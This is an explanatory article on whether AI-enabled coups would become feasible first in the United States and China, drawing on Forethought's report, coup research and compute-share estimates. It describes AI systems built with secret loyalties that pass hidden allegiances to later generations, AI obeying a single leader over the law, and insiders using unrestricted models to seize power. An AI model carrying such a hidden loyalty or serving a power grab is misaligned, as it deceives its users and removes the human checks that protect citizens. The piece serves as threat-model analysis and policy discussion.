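# Why countries at the AI frontier may face AI-enabled coup risk first

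## What is an AI-enabled coup, and what would facing it first mean?

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, using artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that would otherwise need many willing people. No known coup has yet worked this way. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the most detailed account of the idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They argue that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, where ordinary coups are extremely rare. If they are right, the danger might appear first in the countries that build the most advanced AI, currently the United States and China, rather than in the fragile states where coups usually happen.

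### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

Political scientists use the word "coup" more narrowly than newspapers do. After comparing fourteen earlier studies, Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. They do not count a general's blunt advice to Thailand's prime minister to step down in 2008, because it broke no law. They also exclude the fall of Idi Amin in 1979, because a foreign army, Tanzania's, overthrew him. The definition does not require violence, and most coups are bloodless.

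In Niger's July 2023 coup, for example, members of the presidential guard confined President Mohamed Bazoum to his residence and declared his government finished hours later, according to eNCA's *Niger military chief backs coup leaders, but president defiant*. The army command sided with them the next day.

In a self-coup, or executive coup, a leader already in office seizes unlawful power. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. It failed, and he had to lift martial law six hours later at parliament's request, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

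Democratic backsliding is a slower process in which a government's leaders remove the checks on their power step by step, often by legal means. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Hungary as a recent example and Venezuela as the best example of the process running to completion. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson suggests that the backsliding amounted to an executive coup at some point, though nobody can say exactly when.

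The term "AI-enabled coup" is broader than Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. They excluded 52 self-coups from their candidate list because the leader himself was acting, but the most likely culprits in the Forethought report include heads of state. They also include chief executives of AI companies, who hold no state office and would fall outside the standard definition too. The familiar totals (over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010) are therefore a poor guide to the full risk.

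### Why coups have needed people

Anyone who seizes a state by any of these routes needs many other people to go along with it. Soldiers must obey or at least stand aside, and officials must keep the ministries running. Each of these people has to consider what the others will do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on that last point. In *Seizing Power*, he drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why about half of all attempts fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", in the definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one.

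Suppose an officer learns that some of his colleagues have moved against the president. Whatever he thinks of the president or the plotters, he most wants to avoid a bloodbath among fellow soldiers and to avoid ending up on the losing side. His choice therefore depends on what he thinks the other officers will do, and theirs depends partly on what they think he will do. Two outcomes can then sustain themselves, and the officers' private opinions may be the same in both. If everyone expects the government to survive, anyone considering defiance correctly expects to be arrested. If everyone expects the coup to succeed, nobody resists because resistance looks futile, and so the coup succeeds.

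A minority can win a coup if the people who oppose it don't know they are the majority. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a tenth of an army prevailing over a majority that would rather keep the old leader. Public statements matter so much because an officer has to believe that everybody else has heard the same thing, as Singh says in the 2019 interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019). Such statements can also help defenders. When part of the Spanish military rose in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose it, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*.

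Niger's army command behaved in 2023 much as Singh's theory would predict. Balima and Aksar (2023) report in *Niger's army command declares support for military coup* that the command's stated priority was to avoid destabilising the country. The armed forces chief said he was backing the plotters to prevent a deadly clash between rival forces, without claiming to agree with them.

The reviewer in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions how much weight Singh gives to expectations. The reviewer points to a coup that, by Singh's own analysis, failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Loyalty seems a simpler explanation for that than a failure of messaging. The objection is fair, but it matters less here than it does to students of coups, because either loyalty or expectations can stop a coup only while people, rather than AI, do the work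 it depends on.

Civilians matter too, and more so after any shooting is over. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. The outcome in South Korea depended on a few hours of such non-cooperation. Politicians, including the head of Yoon's own party, got into the parliament building and voted to make him reverse his martial law order, while the police and soldiers "were not aggressive", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *South Korea's Democracy Remains Vulnerable*. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office four months later, as Gong (2025) reports in *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*.

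Coups fail when enough people refuse to obey, but some people do obey, so human reluctance is still an uneven safeguard. Newsday reported that the court later ruled that South Korea's national police chief could not stay in his post either, because he had carried out Yoon's orders while clearly aware that they were unlawful.

### What AI would change

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers arrive at by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others guard the weights and sell access over the internet. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models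 at a given time, including those not yet released. *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already use some models without offering them to the public.

A developer that has trained one capable system can copy its weights and run as many copies as its chips allow. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies, assuming each is as efficient as a human brain. This creates a political problem because whoever controls such a workforce does not have to win its support. Stead and Hobbs argue in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace that coalition. The coordination problem Singh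 describes would shrink or vanish, because systems that all take instructions from one person do not have to guess which side the others will join.

The Forethought report identifies three ways in which this could raise the risk of a coup.

One is singular loyalty, where the AI in an institution openly obeys a single leader over the law or the institution's own rules. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson and his co-authors concede that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that military systems in particular would attract a lot of scrutiny. But they worry that a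 leader with real authority might still get his way if he pushed hard in a crisis.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but covertly serves someone else, most likely an executive at a leading AI developer. The executive could have each generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until some of the later systems are running military equipment. In April 2025, this would have been very hard to do unnoticed because it required a lot of technical work by human staff. More capable AI could do that work itself, but it could also get better at detecting hidden loyalties. The report leaves open whether it would help more with hiding them or with detecting them.

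Neither kind of loyalty helps a plotter much unless the state relies on AI for important work. A system that only drafts letters for a ministry would not give anyone control of the country, even if it were perfectly obedient.

Exclusive access arises when a few people can use AI far more capable than anything available to others, whether for political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Unlike the other two dangers, it does not depend on AI being deployed inside the state. A president with that advantage might outmanoeuvre courts and legislators without any robot soldiers, although some variants, such as hacking an army's autonomous weapons, are possible only if the army has fielded them. The advantage comes entirely from the gap in capabilities. The authors accept that if everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check and a small one would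 still struggle to take over a country. Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse, since an executive with better AI than the auditors could hide a secret loyalty from them.

These differences affect which countries are exposed to each risk. Singular and secret loyalty depend on how much of its work a government has automated, which it can do with imported AI. Exclusive access depends on being close to a developer whose models are much better than everyone else's, and few countries have such a developer.

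Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had in mind systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including systems able to control robots that fully replace soldiers. They wrote that all three risk factors required AI "much more advanced" than what existed in early 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the leading developers' code. No army yet fields robots that can do everything its soldiers do. The cognitive part of the threshold therefore looks closer than the physical part. If that holds, exclusive access would become a worry earlier than an automated army.

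### Three meanings of "first"

Facing this risk first could mean that an AI-enabled coup becomes feasible in a country before it does anywhere else, that someone attempts one there first, or that one first succeeds there. A different country might be first in each sense.

Here, a coup counts as feasible when a small group would have a realistic chance of seizing power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Feasibility depends on the AI available, who controls it and what safeguards surround it. Nobody can observe it directly, and a coup could remain feasible in a country for years without anyone attempting one.

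Coup attempts are visible, but they depend on motive, nerve and judgement, and plotters often judge badly. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought for several hours with forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had led the military regime since 2023, before the defence ministry announced that it had regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). That attempt failed, and nothing about it required AI. A reckless officer in a fragile state might likewise be the first to attempt a coup that relies on AI, and fail, while a country where the same plan would have worked saw no attempt.

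It is hard to say how wide that gap would be. Researchers at Forethought suspect that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves able to win. If so, the likelihood of an attempt should depend fairly closely on how feasible a coup is. However, mature democracies have strong norms, and Davidson himself stresses how firmly American soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution. But a norm shared by hundreds of thousands of soldiers protects a country because plotters need those soldiers. Once AI can replace them, restraint has to come from the handful of people who control the AI.

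It can also be hard to tell whether a coup has succeeded. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days, and they entered the August attempt in Niger in their dataset provisionally, with the outcome to be added within a week. This rule works much better for soldiers seizing a presidential palace than for a self-coup carried out gradually. An AI-enabled self-coup might look like ordinary backsliding until it was nearly complete, so historians might identify the first success only afterwards.

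The argument about the United States and China is that an AI-enabled coup would become feasible in frontier countries, those whose own developers build frontier AI, before it became feasible elsewhere. This head start would be doubtful if the necessary AI spread abroad almost as soon as it existed, or if other governments came to depend on AI sooner and guarded it less. Because the claim is about feasibility, neither a failed attempt in another country nor years of calm in the United States and China would refute it. The length of the head start also matters, since several years would be a serious problem for the frontier countries in particular, but a few weeks would hardly distinguish them from other countries.

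## Why might leading AI countries be exposed before fragile states?

Coups today are mostly a problem of fragile states. Anyone who expects AI-enabled coups to become feasible first in the United States or China therefore has to explain why AI would reverse the usual order. The explanation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI exists first in the countries whose developers build it.
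2. A few leaders there, in companies or in government, can use it before their rivals can.
3. Armed forces and government offices there put it to work earlier than those elsewhere.
4. AI can then do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal used to stop coups.
5. So an AI-enabled coup becomes feasible in a frontier country before it becomes feasible anywhere else.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help with a coup, and that a few executives or officials could end up with far better AI than everyone around them. The report also predicts that armies and governments will automate, but it describes this as something competition will push militaries in general to do. It places the frontier of AI development in the United States, and possibly China in future. The view that leading AI countries would be exposed before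 fragile states is an inference from these claims, combined with the assumption that frontier countries would reach each stage sooner. The report itself makes the weaker claim that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

Frontier countries could still be exposed first if they adopt AI slowly, because exclusive access to AI can be dangerous even where the state has automated little. But if they neither get access to AI early nor adopt it early, building it gives them no special exposure.

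### How well the premises hold

The strongest AI exists first where developers build it, almost by definition, but it matters how long it stays there. In April 2025, Forethought's researchers noted that developers were already using models internally for months before releasing them. Employees could use versions with few safety restrictions, while the versions later released to the public had more. A foreign government that buys access over the internet therefore gets a more limited model, and gets it later. Developers who publish a model's weights shorten the delay, since any government with enough compute can then run the model itself.

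Few countries can avoid the delay by building their own frontier AI. The same researchers cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. They compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which high upfront costs and low costs for each extra customer favour a single supplier.

A country's early access to AI helps a plotter only if they can use the AI themselves. Forethought expects this to become easier for people at the top and harder for everyone else. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best model by citing productivity, and a president or general could do so by citing national security. Today many employees need the best models to do their jobs, so many people know what those models can do. If AI took over the research, a company could end most of those employees' access.

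Rival companies are a more immediate check. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capabilities, and that their chatbots were fairly interchangeable. By her account, a president with one company's best model would face opponents who could get something nearly as good from another. She does not find this very reassuring, because she thinks the balance could become extremely precarious in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development.

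The disagreement is about the pace of progress. If AI research ran ten times faster than it does now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present rate. It is hard to see how anyone could overthrow a government with a three-month lead if the pace stayed the same.

But faster progress does not necessarily lengthen the head start. Suppose a coup becomes feasible once AI reaches some fixed level of ability, and foreign developers are three months behind. They will reach that level three months later, however fast everyone is moving. A long head start requires something that keeps the technology from spreading, perhaps a government project that absorbs the private developers. Forethought mentions a US congressional commission that has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and suggests that this kind of centralisation could create a lead of many years.

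This argument is incomplete, because a plotter mostly has to outdo the people who could stop him, and they mostly live in his own country. The president of an importing country might have AI that is six months behind the frontier but still far better than anything his courts, opposition parties or army can use. Building AI at home makes such a large advantage more likely, but a government could also create one by controlling its citizens' access to foreign AI.

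The premise about adoption is well supported as a claim about armies in general. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. Forethought makes a similar prediction and adds that war, or the threat of it, could lead governments to deploy such systems without proper safeguards. Even a partly automated army might be a danger, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

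None of this shows that frontier countries would automate their militaries first. If the pressure to automate comes from armed rivals, it affects any state with a dangerous neighbour, including states that buy their AI abroad. The United States and China might still automate sooner, because each is the other's most capable rival and because AI that designs new weapons would probably do so first for the state where its developer is based. But a country that scrutinises military AI closely may take longer to deploy it.

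*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is not about coups, but it supports the premise that AI can stand in for reluctant people. It argues that societies have served human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed human participation to thrive. As AI displaces people, voting and consumer choice lose force, and so does the less visible influence people have because institutions need them. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. The paper describes a slow process that needs no plotter, in which decision-makers who keep humans involved lose out to competitors who don't.

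Their account makes the premise more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to dismantle the old safeguard on purpose. It also suggests that the protection civilians provide could weaken before any coup begins. A general strike has little force against a government that can run its power stations and ministries without the strikers.

AI systems could also refuse to help with a coup, and Forethought recommends that developers train them to do so and to follow the law. If developers succeeded, an automated army might be a better obstacle to a coup than a human one, whose officers sometimes go along with a plot out of fear or ambition. But copies of one model tend to behave alike. Some human soldiers would refuse an unlawful order even if others obeyed it, whereas the copies may all refuse or all obey, depending on how a small number of people trained the model. Forethought therefore wants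 armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers.

These premises show that frontier countries could be the first to lose the protection that human reluctance to take part in a coup provides. The conclusion that a coup becomes feasible there first also assumes that those countries do not build a replacement in time, although the developers and regulators best placed to build one are there too.

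### Where coups happen now

The historical record suggests that fragile states are more exposed to coups. Powell and Thyne's dataset originally covered 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 36.5% of the attempts and the Americas 31.9%, none of them in the United States or Canada. Europe had 2.6%. The dataset does not sort states by wealth or strength, but the pattern is clear in recent cases. Since 2020, soldiers have taken power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. None of these countries was a rich, long-established democracy, and none builds frontier AI.

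Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal and trust one another to be loyal. If so, AI would change coup risk most in these countries by reducing the need for willing soldiers. A colonel in a fragile state can often find enough of them already, so AI would make less difference there. In the United States, soldiers' unwillingness to take part is the main obstacle to a coup.

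But even if the risk of a coup in the United States rose a hundredfold, it could still be lower than the risk in Niger, because it started near zero. A plotter may also need less capable AI, or less of it, where institutions are weak, because there are fewer people to replace. This is one reason to suspect that developing countries would face AI-enabled coups first.

The record of past coups can help estimate how often plotters act when they have the chance, but it cannot settle when AI-enabled coups will become feasible, because every coup in it relied on people.

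### From feasible first to happening first

Even if AI-enabled coups become feasible in frontier countries first, the first successful one could happen elsewhere. A small calculation, made for this reference with invented inputs, illustrates how much the location of the first success depends on that head start and how much on other factors.

It needs three quantities:

- *f* is the yearly rate of successful AI-enabled coups in the frontier countries taken together, once such coups are feasible there.
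- *g* is the yearly rate in all other countries taken together, once such coups are feasible there.
- *L* is the head start in years.

During the head start, only the frontier countries can have an AI-enabled coup. If the rate is constant, the chance that they get through those years without one is e^(−fL), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. After that, both groups of countries are at risk. The chance that the other countries now have a coup before the frontier countries do is g/(f+g), which is their share of the combined rate. The first coup happens outside the frontier only if both of these things occur, so the chance that a frontier country comes first is:

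1 − e^(−fL) × g/(f+g)

Suppose frontier countries have a four-year head start, after which the coup rate in other countries is 5% a year. If the frontier rate is 0.5% a year, there is a 98% chance that no frontier country has a coup during the head start, and then a 91% chance that the first coup happens elsewhere. Multiplying the two gives an 89% chance that another country is first, which leaves an 11% chance that a frontier country is. If the frontier rate is 10% a year, the two figures fall to 67% and 33%, and the chance that a frontier country is first rises to 78%.

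The table gives the chance for other values, keeping the rate elsewhere at 5%.

| Frontier rate per year (*f*) | No head start | Four years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| 2% | 29% | 34% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% | 59% | 70% |
| 10% | 67% | 78% | 88% |

At the lowest frontier rate, a four-year head start adds only two percentage points to the chance that the first AI-enabled coup happens in a frontier country, because a coup there is so unlikely within those four years. At that rate, the frontier countries would need a head start of about 120 years to have an even chance of coming first. With a four-year head start, they reach an even chance when their rate is about 3.6% a year. Someone who thinks American and Chinese institutions would keep the rate well below that should expect the first AI-enabled coup to happen elsewhere, even if they accept every premise of the argument.

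The rate elsewhere matters just as much, and 5% may be too low. It means one AI-enabled coup every twenty years across all the countries outside the frontier combined. Between 1950 and 2010, the world averaged almost four successful ordinary coups a year. If there were one AI-enabled coup for every ten of those, *g* would be about 37% a year. With a four-year head start, the chance that a frontier country has the first AI-enabled coup would then be 3% at the lower frontier rate of 0.5%, and 47% at the higher rate of 10%.

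Plotters in fragile states who can already win with a few hundred soldiers may have little reason to rely on AI, which they may not understand or trust. These states could therefore keep having frequent coups, almost none of them AI-enabled.

The formula also assumes constant rates, although the danger would probably grow as AI improved and shrink as governments learned to guard against it. It assumes that coups become feasible in every other country on the same day, and that the risk lasts until a coup succeeds. If good safeguards spread around the world just as the head start ended, coups could happen only in the frontier countries during the head start. The chance of one during a four-year head start would be about 2% at the lower frontier rate and 33% at the higher.

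### What a coup in a leading country could reach

Even someone who expects the first AI-enabled coup to happen elsewhere might worry more about one in a frontier country. Forethought's researchers argue that very rapid AI development could make one country so dominant over all others that whoever seized power there could effectively control the rest of the world. A junta in a small country that imports its AI could not do this, however good the AI was, because a foreign supplier could cut it off and stronger states could contain it.

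This claim is about how much a coup would matter, and it doesn't show that frontier countries would face the risk first. It also depends on one country pulling far ahead. If the United States and China stay close in AI capability, someone who seized power in either would still have a powerful rival abroad.

Control on this scale might not look like a coup. In an interview with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most generous benefits. People are getting rich and see little to object to. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. They come to control the United States, and eventually the world, without any single event that brings down the government.

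The most specific estimates of this wider danger appeared in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026 under the author's LessWrong forum username. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. That figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

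Heads of government are involved in most of that 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader allying with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader come to about 8%. nonplus puts them that low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

These are one person's judgements, given with wide ranges. The author explains that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. They also concern a different event from a national coup. An autocrat who already holds power at home could end up controlling the future without overthrowing anyone if his country overtook the democracies. A general who used AI to seize a medium-sized country would not count unless he went on to control much more. The 23%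 covers an indefinite future under two large assumptions, so nobody can convert it into a yearly rate of coups in the United States or China and use it as *f* in the formula above.

The estimates are more useful as a guide to the likely culprits. Forethought's 2025 report put company executives alongside heads of state, whereas nonplus gives most of the weight to heads of government. If nonplus is right, the claim that leaders in frontier countries get the best AI early needs more support. A chief executive can access the company's newest model directly, but a president who wants to use it against his own country's institutions first has to get it from the company.

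## How much of the world's frontier AI do the United States and China hold?

The argument focuses on the United States and China because few other countries have developers near the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They cite an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that tracks government-backed projects to build up domestic AI. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which presents the index, also reports that American and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked models on a public leaderboard in July 2026.

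The 90% figure is a rough estimate based on data from May 2025. It comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which added up the performance of 417 known clusters of AI chips. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) explains that CNAS's own database leaves out American and Chinese projects. In Epoch AI's data, the United States had 74.5% of the total and China 14.1%, or just under 89% together. The European Union had 4.8%, Norway 1.8% and Japan 1.4%.

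The clusters on Epoch's list made up only 10–20% of the world's AI compute. The list included less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself and about 2% of those Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

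Epoch also sorted the clusters by physical location, and customers abroad rent computing time on many of them. CNAS describes location when it puts 90% of the compute "in" the two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski use the word "control", which is a stronger claim than the count can support.

### The latest split

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published on 27 October 2026, gives a broader estimate based on customs records. These records give a good idea of where advanced AI chips end up because nearly all of the chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part. By this estimate, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The combined share is therefore closer to 82% than to 90%.

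The American share is growing, and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of its chips are less powerful.

Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Even if the customs-based estimate missed all 660,000, adding them would raise China's share only from 10% to about 15%.

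Counting compute by owner gives similar results. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total American share must be higher, because those five do not include SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data and puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the electrical power its chips need.

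| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | 74.5% | 14.1% |
| Compute added, by the country where it ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Compute owned by five American firms | End of 2025 | 71% | Not applicable |
| Power needs of chips, by owner | 2026 forecast | Not given here | About 11% |

These counts don't measure how much compute a country's companies can use. Chinese firms can rent chips in other countries that someone else owns. Epoch AI notes that this is generally legal under US export controls, and its smuggling estimate excludes such rentals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would extend the controls to remote access, including access to data centres inside the United States. Until such a bill becomes law, the 10% figure probably understates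 the compute available to Chinese developers.

The writer Dror Poleg comes closer to measuring actual use by adding up the compute used to train notable models, grouped by the developer's country. American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of it. His chart covers only a selection of models, not everything a country does with AI, but training determines who has a frontier model first.

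### Why other countries cannot keep up

The cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A wealthy government could pay for one very expensive training run. But if it took three years to build the data centre and assemble a team, the leaders would by then be spending 8 to 43 times as much on each run as when it started.

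South Korea is a good example because it is trying harder than most countries. A government-backed consortium led by SK Telecom trained a large model from scratch, using at most 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. In 2025, Epoch recorded plans for 550,000 newer, faster chips at the Colossus 2 data centre. Not all of a data centre's chips are used for a single model, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between training runs, but the Korean project was still far smaller.

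Most governments spend far less than South Korea's ambitions would require. The ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90% of the disclosed investment in the 184 projects that CNAS tracks. The other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. The University of Cape Town has about $4.2 million for a shared computing facility that should serve 100 researchers in its first year. By contrast, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US economic output.

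Money would not solve the problem quickly. CNAS (2026) found in May that the supply of AI chips had become a binding constraint, and that new factories take years to build. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If a country buys the same amount of compute every year, its share of new compute therefore falls by more than half each year.

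Many governments have responded by adapting models built by others. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. A ministry can get a useful assistant in the national language this way, but the country's leaders still won't have better AI than the rest of the world.

These costs explain which countries lead, but they explain less about how long the head start lasts, because a country can reach the level of AI capability a coup requires without ever matching the frontier.

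### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best-documented estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI comes from Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, then measures how long Chinese developers took to match scores American models had already reached. Between 2023 and about the end of 2025, every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months.

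More recent estimates of the American lead differ. In November 2026 the China analyst Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Woodward and Rogoyski say that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. If most of the open-weight models in Epoch's comparison were Chinese, the gap between the two countries on that index is unlikely to have been longer than four months.

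Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the gap. Developers release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. China is nine months behind if its model is compared with the January model, but three months behind if it is compared with the July model, which it has not yet matched. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores. In this example, the American line passes 105 in April, which makes the gap six months.

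The best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in Stanford University's annual review of AI, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That small gap could still mean a lag of several months if scores on the test rise slowly.

A model's average score across many tests may not reflect the abilities that matter most to a coup plotter. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a test built on 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten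 for the strongest closed models.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results. This makes the comparison more relevant to coup risk, because the concern is insiders who might use a model without its safeguards. But the comparison covers only one Chinese model and one kind of skill, and no public test can measure the gap between American and Chinese companies' unreleased models.

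China may find it hard to close the gap with its own chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese companies are also investing much less. Alibaba plans to put over $53 billion into AI over three years, while four American firms plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings.

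### Who inside a country could use it

A large national share does not by itself give anyone in the country the means to seize power. In Epoch AI's 2025 count, Norway had more AI compute than Japan, but the chips would be useless to a Norwegian minister unless he could take over the data centres and obtain a frontier model to run on them. The same is true of American chips in the Gulf. In the United States, the compute belongs to several rival companies, and Epoch finds that the top AI developers do not use most of the world's supply.

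Most frontier developers also do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An executive who controlled the best model in the world might therefore have to run it on another company's machines, and that company could notice what the executive was doing or shut the model down.

A coup leader would need many chips because the number of chips limits how many copies of the model can work at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip could run ten copies and each copy could do one official's work. South Korea's 1,536 chips could then do the work of about 15,000 officials, and the 550,000 planned for Colossus 2 could do the work of 5.5 million.

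How much this matters depends on what the plotter wants AI to do. A few hundred copies might be plenty for planning a political strategy or finding weaknesses in a computer network, but replacing the staff of ministries and police forces would take far more.

But a small state has fewer people to replace, and even a small share of the world's compute can run many AI workers. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, and China has a tenth of the world's, then the world has about 20 million. One per cent of that is 200,000, which would run two million AI workers at ten copies per H100-equivalent. The concentration of compute is a good reason to think that most countries cannot train a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to think that they could not run enough copies of one to replace their officials if they had the weights or a willing supplier.

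### One class or two?

American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading AI models, and no other country had as much as 2% of the compute in Epoch's 2025 count.

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and on Epoch's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. If an AI-enabled coup becomes feasible at some fixed level of AI ability, an American company will probably reach that level first, with a Chinese company following perhaps four to nine months later. Countries that import American models might get that ability sooner than China does. If American developers released a model three months after finishing it, the French or Japanese government could be using it before any Chinese company had matched it.

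Unlike those importers, China does not need a foreign company's permission to use frontier AI. The United States can cut off foreign users, as its export controls on two of Anthropic's models showed in June 2026, but a Chinese leader could turn to developers in his own jurisdiction. CNAS finds it hard to envision any national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term. China's independence is limited because its developers still use smuggled and rented chips, but no foreign government could switch off a model already running on chips in China.

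The two countries can therefore reasonably be grouped together when the question is whether a leader could get powerful AI without foreign consent. But this doesn't justify assuming they have the same head start, because there is strong evidence of an early lead in capabilities for the United States, while China may have no lead over countries that can buy the newest American models.

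## How closely are AI developers tied to governments?

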